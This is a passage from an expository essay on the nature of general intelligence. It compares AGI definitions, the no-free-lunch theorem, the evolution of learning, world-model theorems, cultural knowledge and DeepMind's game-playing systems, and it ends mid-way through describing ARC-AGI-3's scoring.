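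Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, makes a fair criticism of this definition. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning skills efficiently, but accepts that such learning is a sign of intelligence.

### Scoring breadth directly

Other researchers measure what a system can do now. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks, with each task weighted by how likely it is to come up. This has much the same form as Legg and Hutter's sum, except that the evaluator chooses the weights. Dhar and colleagues also measure how performance changes with difficulty, because two models could have the same average even if one fails only the easiest tasks and the other only the hardest.

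*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its abilities and its skill at them. Its scoring gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, the company's newest main model at the time, scored 57%.

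GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. Hendrycks and colleagues include learning in their definition, but mostly as one of ten equally weighted abilities. A model that was perfect at everything else could score 90% without being able to remember anything from one session to the next. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason, and doubts that a system with no such memory deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) adds that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole, and argues for applying the same principle to machines. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, both models would score zero overall.

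The imaginary systems come out very differently under the three kinds of definition.

| Definition | Table of stored answers | Fast learner on its first morning |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Low, because it cannot adjust | High, because the total includes what it earns after learning |
| Chollet | Zero, because its makers supplied the solutions | High |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High, except on storing new memories | Close to zero, because it cannot yet read the questions |

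Real systems raise the same difficulty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under Chollet's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Economic definitions gave no clear answer. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so others might score some cases differently, but more data about the systems would not make the definitions agree.

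### What no learner can do

The "no free lunch" theorem rules out a system that is general in the widest sense, one that learns every possible task better than its rivals. It proves that any two learning methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems when every problem has the same weight.

For example, suppose an animal finds a kind of berry that turns from green to pink to red as it ripens. At each stage the berry is either safe to eat (1) or unsafe (0), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. The animal has tried the green and pink berries and has to guess about the red ones. The last column shows how it does if it always guesses that red is the same as pink.

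| Green | Pink | Red | Guess "same as pink" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right |

Suppose the animal found that green was unsafe and pink was safe. Two patterns fit, 0-1-0 and 0-1-1, and they differ only in whether red is safe. Whatever the animal found about green and pink, two such patterns would remain, so if all eight patterns are equally likely, it has learned nothing about red. Every rule for guessing red, including "same as pink" and "opposite of pink", is right in four of the eight cases.

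Suppose that ripening changes a berry's safety at most once. This rules out 0-1-0 and 1-0-1. "Same as pink" is now right in four of the six remaining cases, and "opposite of pink" in only two. An animal that has found green unsafe and pink safe can be certain that red is safe. The theorem still holds, because "same as pink" fails on both excluded patterns.

The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is best on all possible problems, but not one that does well on the problems the world presents, which are highly structured. As Chollet notes, the theorem assumes that all problems have equal weight, which isn't true of the tasks that matter in our universe. He adds that people are powerful learners because of the assumptions they are born with.

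Goldfeder and colleagues apply the theorem more broadly, citing it against any definition of AGI that covers every computable task, including Legg and Hutter's. But Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so the theorem does not apply to their average, and some agents do better on it than others. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many. This is a good objection to a system that has to master every task in advance, but it is much weaker against a learner, which needs to spend effort only on the tasks it meets and can reuse what they have in common.

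### Are people general?

In December 2025, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly over the question. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized and only seems general to us. As an example, he said people play chess badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory.

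Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in principle a system built like a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He also thought LeCun was focusing on the wrong aspect of chess. Hassabis was impressed that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

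In their paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors replied that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. They added that we feel general because we don't notice what we cannot do.

Chollet had already collected some examples of this. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, which resembles navigation, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. They are excellent at shape-fitting puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and nearly helpless in four. Chollet compares this with physical fitness. A fit person's body can swim, climb and play basketball, which is remarkable given that it evolved on the savannah, but it would not survive on Venus.

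These examples are better evidence for LeCun than the number of possible problems. With only ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible cases, and 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to label them. Nearly all of those labellings have no pattern, so no learner, human or machine, could do better than memorise them. Chess and finding the longest route do have structure, and computers exploit it better than people do.

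Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is not very strong either. A system that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one from experience. A person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's instructions by hand without having learned to play chess that way, and an ordinary laptop is as close to a Turing machine as a brain is. His point about inventing chess and aircraft is stronger because it concerns things people have actually learned and made.

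Much of the dispute is about what to compare people with. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that many researchers think people can be generalists without being the best at everything, particularly compared with a calculator. This is enough for Argument A, because people do play chess and build aircraft, even if a machine plays better chess. LeCun and his co-authors themselves write that people can quickly learn a wide range of incredible things.

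### Why the g factor is something else

Psychologists also use the phrase "general intelligence", usually to mean the *g* factor. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The *g* factor is a single score that captures as much as possible of what the tests have in common, and it typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's results. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it describes how abilities correlate, not how many there are.

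If everybody had exactly the same abilities, there would be no *g* factor, however many things people could do. Conversely, if better pocket calculators were faster at all four operations of arithmetic, their speeds would have a strong common factor, even though every calculator could do only arithmetic. A high *g* score means that a person does well compared with other people who took the same tests, and it doesn't measure performance on tasks that no human can do.

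Krakauer looked for a similar factor in language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. He collected 39 models from 2019 to 2025. For the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the differences in their scores. Part of the explanation is that later models were better than early ones at everything. The models had also learned from much of the same text.

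On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The newer group included models trained to reason at length, which did especially well at mathematics. Krakauer treats the fall as provisional because the newer group had only four models and the earlier one eight. The best scores on the main benchmarks kept rising over the same years, so the common factor appears to have weakened while models became more capable.

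## The argument that breadth comes from learning

Argument A starts from the premise that neither a designer nor evolution could store skills for tasks that nobody foresaw. For animals this is close to true by definition, because natural selection keeps what helped earlier generations. For the same reason, selection can't have favoured the ability to learn rocketry. That ability must have developed from some kind of learning that helped our ancestors in their own lifetimes, so the first question is why animals learn at all.

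### When learning pays

*On the Evolution of Learning* describes two kinds of world in which learning would not evolve. If nothing ever changes, an animal may as well be born with the right behaviour and avoid the effort of learning it. If the past gives no information about the future, there is nothing to learn. The biologist David Stephens (1991) argued that learning is advantageous between these extremes, where conditions change from one generation to the next but stay regular within an animal's life.

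A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that in any generation either blue or yellow flowers have the most nectar. Let *f* be the share of generations in which blue is better, and *r* the chance that a bee's first few visits point it to the better colour. A bee born with a preference for blue is right with probability *f*. A bee that goes by its first visits is right with probability *r*, but those visits cost it something, *c*. If blue is better at least half the time, learning pays when

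*r* − *c* > *f*.

With a cost of 0.1, the two kinds of bee do as follows.

| World | *f* | *r* | Born preferring blue | Learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes between generations, steady within one | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Almost always the same | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Changes from hour to hour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, tested this reasoning on fruit flies, in work supervised by Stephens. The flies chose where to lay their eggs after an experience that pointed to one of two places. Across 30 generations she varied how often the same choice was the right one (the "fixity" of the best action, like *f*) and how well experience pointed to it (its reliability, like *r*). Whether learning evolved depended on the two together. It evolved where experience was reliable and the best choice kept changing,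 while a fixed best choice and unreliable experience favoured flies that did not learn. Because she set the environment herself, the experiment could show that the environment caused the difference in learning, which comparisons between wild species can't easily do.

In a second experiment, she made smells reliable for some populations and colours reliable for others. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable smells learned more readily about smells than about colours, and flies from populations with reliable colours did the reverse. This resembles the rat's readiness to connect illness with taste, except that an experimenter produced it. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review, discusses these flies and also birds that learn more readily to leave a place where they have just found food than to return to it. That makes sense if the food is nectar and the bird has just emptied the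 flower.

The rule is not exact. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, found that learning improved even in flies for which the same choice was always best, although the simple model predicts a fixed preference in that case. They object to sorting behaviour into learned and innate, because the learned and innate parts of a response can affect each other's evolution. For instance, a weak inborn preference for the right fruit might be more useful to a fly that can strengthen it by learning.

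These results explain why evolution leaves some things to be learned from experience, but they don't explain breadth. Selection made the flies better at learning about smells or colours that had mattered to their ancestors, which is much narrower than being able to learn things that had mattered to none of them.

### Birds in places their ancestors never saw

People have released birds far outside their native range, and each release is a rough test of how a species copes with somewhere new. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, Daniel Sol and colleagues (2005) used records of more than 600 releases and found that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. They also counted how often ornithologists had reported each kind of bird eating a new food or using a new feeding technique, and concluded that large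 brains helped mainly by making birds more inventive.

This evidence from animals other than people supports the second premise, that broadly competent systems do tasks nobody prepared them for. It is weaker evidence about learning, because brain size is a crude measure of the ability to learn and a new feeding technique may come partly from boldness or luck. Many of the new places were also fairly familiar. For example, a European finch released in New Zealand could find farms where settlers had planted European crops.

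Humans are the extreme case. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares compare us with the peregrine falcon, which dives through the air at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface. Neither animal can do what the other does, but people have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in metal craft they designed.

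### Routes and maps

Some ways of learning apply to more situations than others. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, since Beth has to plan, but Beth can drive to places she has never visited. She can also find routes that avoid rush-hour traffic, or even help to lay out the streets of another town.

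The difference grows with the size of the town. Twenty places have 20 × 19 = 380 routes between them, counting each direction separately, and Alice would have to memorise every one to match what Beth can work out from a single map. If a bridge closes, Beth crosses out one line on her map, while Alice has to relearn each route that used the bridge and may not know which routes those are until she reaches it.

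A map helps with many journeys because they share streets, but it doesn't help Beth play chess. The example therefore explains how learning transfers between related tasks better than it explains how one person can drive, play chess and cook. For that, Beth would need knowledge that applies to all three, or a general skill at making the equivalent of a map for each. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that there are reusable "mental gears" of this sort.

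### What a general agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that something like Beth's map is unavoidable. An agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals, each taking several steps, must contain an accurate world model, an internal representation that lets a system work out what would follow from its actions. In the theorem, the model is a set of estimates of

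P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

the probability that the environment moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the agent takes action *a*.

The proof makes these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The probabilities never change.
- From any state, some series of actions can lead to any other state.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from, and given the same history and the same goal it always makes the same choice.

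A goal may be a state to reach now, at the next step or eventually. It may also be a sequence of such states, and the number of states in the sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. Goals can also include alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault.

For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's, where δ is between 0 and 1. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time.

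### Reading the model from the agent's choices

An observer can recover the model by giving the agent dilemmas and watching which option it chooses. Suppose a robot works in a building with a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes, a number the observer doesn't know. The robot's goal is to push the door ten times, coming back to it after each attempt, and have it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first move has to show which of these results it is aiming for.

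When *r* is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of more than six is 65%, so a perfect robot aims for more than six. When *r* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it switches to aiming for at most seven. A perfect robot would switch at that point only if the door opened on about 65% to 74% of pushes. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, that range would be about a tenth as wide. The observer has therefore learned roughly how often the door opens, without having pushed it or looked inside the robot.

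An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never more than

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.24 at a depth of 10, 0.07 at a depth of 100 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,000. Long goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), but does so on goals of depth 1,000, must still contain an estimate within about 0.06 of the truth.

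The limit is much less useful for rare events. If the door falls off its hinges on one push in a thousand, the permitted error at a depth of 100, with δ = 0.2, is about 0.005, or five times the probability. A competent agent might therefore treat the accident as impossible.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals, because the need for a model comes from having to plan several steps ahead. A robot choosing between two buttons needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any useful estimate of a probability.

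They also tried the method on trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives. This suggests the condition is stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this simple.

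### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state of the environment. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, though with some trade-offs.

An agent that may act at random could answer the dilemma about the door by tossing a coin. One of the two results must happen, so the agent would succeed half the time whatever the door is like, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. An observer would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be less than ½, and the guaranteed estimate is less precise.

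The extension to hidden states covers even a robot that can't tell one place from another. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so a robot that sees nothing can wander at random until it has pushed the door the required number of times. Its only real decision is the first one, about which outcome is more likely. The goals also refer to what the door actually did, so the robot might succeed without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if there were a penalty for slowness. If the goals concerned only what the robot could observe, a robot that observed nothing would need no model at all.

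A third result in the paper is the most useful for judging Argument A, because it shows that a less general agent is enough. In the original proof, "at most six openings" covers a huge number of sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes uses dilemmas between two sequences, such as "the door opens *r* times in a row" and "it stays shut *s* times in a row". With our door, the probability of three openings in a row is 0.34 and that of a single failure is 0.30, so a perfect robot prefers the three openings. The probability of four openings in a row is only 0.24, so the robot prefers the single failure to that. Together, these two choices imply that the door opens on between about 68% and 72% of pushes. The error also shrinks faster than in the original theorem as the goals become longer.

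### Containing a model and having learned it

Richens and colleagues write that a general agent "must have learned" its model, but their proof shows only that the agent contains one. The proof depends on the agent's choices, not on how it came to make them, so it would still hold if a designer who knew the building had typed in the 70%. A car's navigation system, for example, contains the same kind of map as Beth's without having learned it. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, only that its choices contain the information.

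The step from "contains" to "learned" requires the condition from Stephens's model. Suppose the robot has to work in many buildings whose doors differ, so that numbers typed in for one building lead it to bad choices in the next. If it comes to do well at long goals in each building, it must by then contain the right numbers for each. If nobody knew the buildings beforehand, it can only have got those numbers from experience. It would not do well on its first morning in a building, because it has to push some doors to get the numbers. Richens and colleagues similarly say that where nobody can model an environment in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning on the spot, no faster than it can try things out.

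Moving between buildings also takes a different kind of knowledge from pursuing new goals in one building. Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) had earlier shown that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues argue that this is strictly more knowledge than their later theorem requires. An agent can plan perfectly in one place knowing only that two things change together, but if somebody alters one of them, it needs to know which was the cause.

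This reasoning also shows a fault in the third premise of Argument A, that a system must have learned any skill nobody stored in it. A pocket calculator has never learned anything, and nobody stored the product of 7,384 and 2,915 in it, but it can work out the answer using a built-in method. In much the same way, Deep Blue found moves that nobody had stored.

The premise needs to be limited to tasks that depend on facts about the world that a system could not work out from what was built in. A system that can do such a task must have learned those facts. This covers building rockets, because nobody could work out how hot a fuel burns or how much strain an alloy can take just by thinking. It covers mathematics and chess less well, because a chess player with unlimited time could work out the best move from the rules. Human players have limited time and get much of their skill from practice,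 but that is a fact about people that doesn't follow from the argument.

### A large box of tools

If people can work things out from built-in parts, their breadth may come mostly from having a great many parts, as the economist Robin Hanson suggests on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He notes that some single-celled organisms can live on a wide range of materials because they keep a large stock of enzymes, many more than they need in any one place. Keeping this stock takes a lot of resources, but the spare enzymes make it easy for new combinations to evolve. He compares this to simple electronic circuits with four inputs and four outputs. Four logic gates are enough to build any of these circuits, but random changes easily produce new ones only when there are about sixteen gates.

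Hanson thinks the human brain may contain an extra-large set of mental tools, each perhaps highly refined, and simple ways of searching for combinations that do a job. He points out that people use less of the brain as they get better at a task, and can often recover an ability after an injury by using other parts. Both facts fit his view, but they would also fit a brain with one general method of learning and plenty of spare capacity.

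The toolbox does not remove the need for learning, because something has to choose the tools. A brain with 100 tools could pick five of them in 75,287,520 ways, even ignoring how they are connected. Trying one set every second would take more than two years. Hanson says that this search happens partly through evolution, partly within each person's life and partly through culture. The part within a person's life counts as learning by the test used earlier, because different experiences would have led that person to different combinations. Evolution can't have selected the combinations for tasks that no ancestor faced.

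Hanson's proposal is mostly about the tools people learn with. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether generality has a central trick. If it doesn't, he expects machines to improve fairly steadily as people collect more and better tools, with occasional jumps when a tool is unusually powerful or is the last one needed for an important job.

### Modules and the frame problem

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby went further in *Origins of Domain Specificity* (1994), arguing that a mind made only of general-purpose mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. One reason was that success means different things in different parts of life. A good meal and a good mate have little in common, so a general learner would have no single standard for recognizing its mistakes. Another was that some facts cannot be observed within one lifetime. For example,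 nobody can observe that helping a sister spreads the genes one shares with her, because the effect takes generations to appear.

Cosmides and Tooby also appealed to the frame problem, which AI researchers met when they tried to write programs that reason about actions. Almost anything might be relevant to almost anything else, and a system that has to consider it all will never finish. Ten decisions with four options each already allow more than a million (4¹⁰) courses of action. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that the mind must contain many specialised mechanisms, or modules, each with built-in knowledge of its own kind of problem.

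Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald replied in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (2005). They accepted that people have specialised mechanisms but argued that general ones evolved too, to handle problems that do not recur in the same form. On their view, built-in motives supply the standard of success. A person feels hunger when something is wrong and stops feeling it when the problem is fixed, but the feeling doesn't specify how to get food. The person can look for a way using general abilities such as reasoning and learning by association. The motive narrows the search, so a hungry person doesn't consider every possible action.

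This is a good reply, but it concedes that the general mechanisms work only because built-in motives and biases guide them. Cosmides and Tooby therefore have a strong case against a blank slate, but Argument A doesn't require one. Their case for modules is most convincing for problems that recurred in the same form over many generations, such as choosing food or avoiding snakes, and Stephens's model also predicts built-in behaviour in those conditions. A module that evolved for a recurring problem may help with a new one, as the ability to recognise objects helps people to read, but it can't contain the details of the new problem, such as the alphabet.

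*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* is an exploratory forum post about whether human intelligence is one general method or an ensemble of narrow ones. It relies on evidence from face recognition. Some people with brain damage can no longer tell faces apart but can still recognise objects, and a few have the reverse problem. At six months, babies are about as good at distinguishing monkey faces as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. Infants raised among people of one race similarly become worse at recognising faces of other races.

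The post treats this narrowing as evidence against a general method, since a fully general system for faces would have no reason to narrow. But it is also evidence of learning, because a baby brought up among different faces becomes good at those instead. An adult's specialised skill can therefore come partly from experience, and the post allows that a general intelligence might work by producing narrow mechanisms as it needs them. It also mentions that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille. The specialised parts of an adult brain may therefore not all have been specialised at birth.

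### Knowledge that no one person could have worked out

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that people are not especially good at solving new problems alone and that most of what they can do comes from techniques that earlier generations accumulated. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but they did not prepare it safely. Burke and Wills died. John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had brains like those of the Yandruwandha and a strong reason to find a safe method, but they had not inherited the knowledge of how to prepare nardoo.

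Many animals have culture in a simpler sense. Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out that rats, pigeons, chimpanzees and octopuses all learn behaviour from one another. But an individual could learn most of this behaviour by itself, and there are only a few good examples of animal traditions that build up over many generations. Using mathematical models, Boyd and Richerson found that the ability to copy complicated behaviour does not easily become established, because the first animal to have it is surrounded by others that do nothing complicated enough to be worth copying.

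Copying alone can't explain where the knowledge comes from, either. Game-theory models treat animals that learn for themselves as producers of information and copiers as scroungers. Copiers do very well while they are rare, because most of the animals around them have checked the environment themselves. As copying spreads, more copiers imitate other copiers, whose information may be out of date, and the advantage shrinks until the two strategies do equally well. A population gains from culture in the long run only if some of its members keep discovering things and the others preserve the improvements.

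Henrich's account changes what Argument A can claim about an individual. No one person knows how to build a moon rocket, from mining the ore to calculating the orbit. A large group learned to do it over centuries, and each engineer has learned only a part. So if breadth means the range of tasks done now, much of human breadth belongs to the group. A person's own breadth lies more in what they could learn than in what they can already do.

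Being surrounded by culture is also not enough without a brain that can absorb it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee named Gua alongside their baby son, Donald, and treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua was better at several tasks at first. But after nine months Donald had started to imitate her food calls, while she had not learned to say a word, perhaps partly because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices.

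## What AI systems show about learning and breadth

Engineers can remove a program's built-in knowledge to see how much it learns without it, which nobody can do with a person. Between 2016 and 2020, DeepMind repeatedly removed something that people had supplied in the series of game programs that began with AlphaGo. Each new program was at least as strong as the one before, and the later ones could learn more games.

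### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo first learned from human games, as David Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). One network trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' games to predict the human's move. The program then improved by playing against versions of itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, a tree search used both networks to decide which continuations to explore. The designers also gave the networks information about each position that matters to Go players, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones and whether a "ladder", a common capturing sequence, would succeed.

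AlphaGo Zero (2017) received no human games and none of those descriptions. Its single network saw only where the stones were, where they had been over the last few moves, and whose turn it was. It began by playing at random. On each turn, a search guided by the network usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone, and training moved the network's choices toward the search's. Apart from a small term that stops the weights from growing too large, the loss for each position was

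(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*).

Here *v* is the network's forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and *z* is the actual result. For each move *a*, *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gave it, and π(*a*) is the share of the search that explored it. The second part works like the loss for a language model, with π as the target instead of the next word. As the network improved, the search improved too, which gave the network better moves to copy.

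DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. The human-trained network started out stronger and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours. Since the designs were the same, this is good evidence that the human games had become a limit. But AlphaGo had learned from those games rather than having that knowledge built in, so removing them changed only what the program learned from.

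Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from things people added. A newer type of network was worth about 600 points on the Elo scale, the rating system that chess players use, and merging the two networks into one was worth about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−600/400)) ≈ 0.97,

or 97 points from 100 games.

AlphaZero (2018) no longer used the symmetries of the Go board, and the same method learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. It needed so few because its network was good at picking out the moves worth considering. Marcus pointed out, however, that it still had the rules of each game.

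MuZero (2020) had to look ahead without being given the rules of the game. Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules with three learned functions. The first turns what the program has observed into a "hidden state", a set of numbers inside the network. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state, picks out promising actions and estimates how well the game will go from there. The search links these predictions into sequences. Training requires accurate predictions but doesn't require a hidden state to depict the board, so this world model can leave out whatever has no effect on the score. DeepMind still gave the program the legal moves for the actual board position, but not for the positions it considered during the search.

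| Program | What people no longer supplied | Games | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | (starting point) | Go | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and descriptions of positions | Go | Won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee |
| AlphaZero | Go's symmetries | Go, chess, shogi | Won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero; in 1,000 games against Stockfish, won 155 and lost 6 |
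| MuZero | The rules, for looking ahead | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games | Equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record average score on Atari |

The breadth in this table belongs to the learning method, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The MuZero network that plays chess can't play Pac-Man. Generality in the second sense, the range of things that could be learned, grew from one game to sixty. The learning also took a huge amount of practice. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, more than any person could play in a lifetime.

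### One set of settings, and a rule that no person wrote

A method that can learn many tasks may still need an expert to adjust it for each one. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reduced this work with DreamerV3, a program that used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot control (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, *Nature*, 2025). It learns a world model from experience and then practises on sequences of events that the model predicts, so it needs much less real experience than trying everything out would.

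DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without watching people play. A player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools before reaching a diamond. The researchers rewarded the program for each of twelve milestones along the way, so it learned how to reach each one but did not have to discover that an iron pickaxe was worth having. Like MuZero, it trained afresh for every task.

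Another *Nature* paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, replaced a more basic human contribution, part of the rule that turns experience into changes in the weights. People had written that rule in the systems described so far. Here a second network supplied part of it by setting targets for each agent's predictions and choices. Many agents learned under the same rule in many environments, and an outer process adjusted the rule to increase the agents' reward. The resulting rule outperformed every existing one on the standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading methods on tests that had played no part in its discovery. A rule discovered in a more varied set of environments did better in new environments.

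This is a partial exception to Byrnes's observation in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. It is only partial because people wrote the outer process.

### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while and is satisfying to do. Progress then stalls, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought researchers should build in only the methods for finding and capturing complexity, and let the machine discover the content itself.

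Sutton's lesson is not quite the same as Argument A, because he named two methods that benefit from more computing power, search and learning. Deep Blue, one of his examples of success, had a largely hand-made evaluation of positions, but he credits its victory to deep search, which many chess researchers had regarded as mere brute force.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the human design had moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people built in convolution, the wiring pattern that Marcus pointed out in AlphaZero. People also choose the network's layout and assemble enormous collections of examples, where a child might need only a few. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count all this human work and the cost of the computing.

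The DeepMind series supports Brooks on this point. AlphaGo Zero contained less human knowledge of Go than AlphaGo but more human knowledge of how to build networks. Knowledge of networks is less specific, though, because a better network design helps with chess as well as Go and contains no skill at either. Argument A is about skills for particular tasks, so Brooks's objection doesn't refute it. The rewards are a better example for Brooks, since the twelve milestones in Minecraft would be useless in any other game.

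### Games without instructions

In all these cases, people chose a task, and the system then trained on it. Argument A also covers tasks that nobody prepared the system for, and ARC-AGI-3, the third test in Chollet's series, comes closer to that. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, made 135 video games for the test in its own small studio (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It published 25 of them, uses another 55 to test companies' models through their online services, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

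The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though some games don't allow all of these. Nothing changes until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. In one public game, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen by turning the container the right way before dipping it.

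Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The games use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Like Chollet's first puzzles, they rely only on ideas that their designers regard as basic to human thought, such as symmetry and gravity. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked at whether one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts.

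To set a human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this threshold, and does not mean that every person can solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

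The score compares a model's actions with that baseline. If people needed *h* actions and the model needed *a*, the level's score is

S = (*h* / *a*)²,

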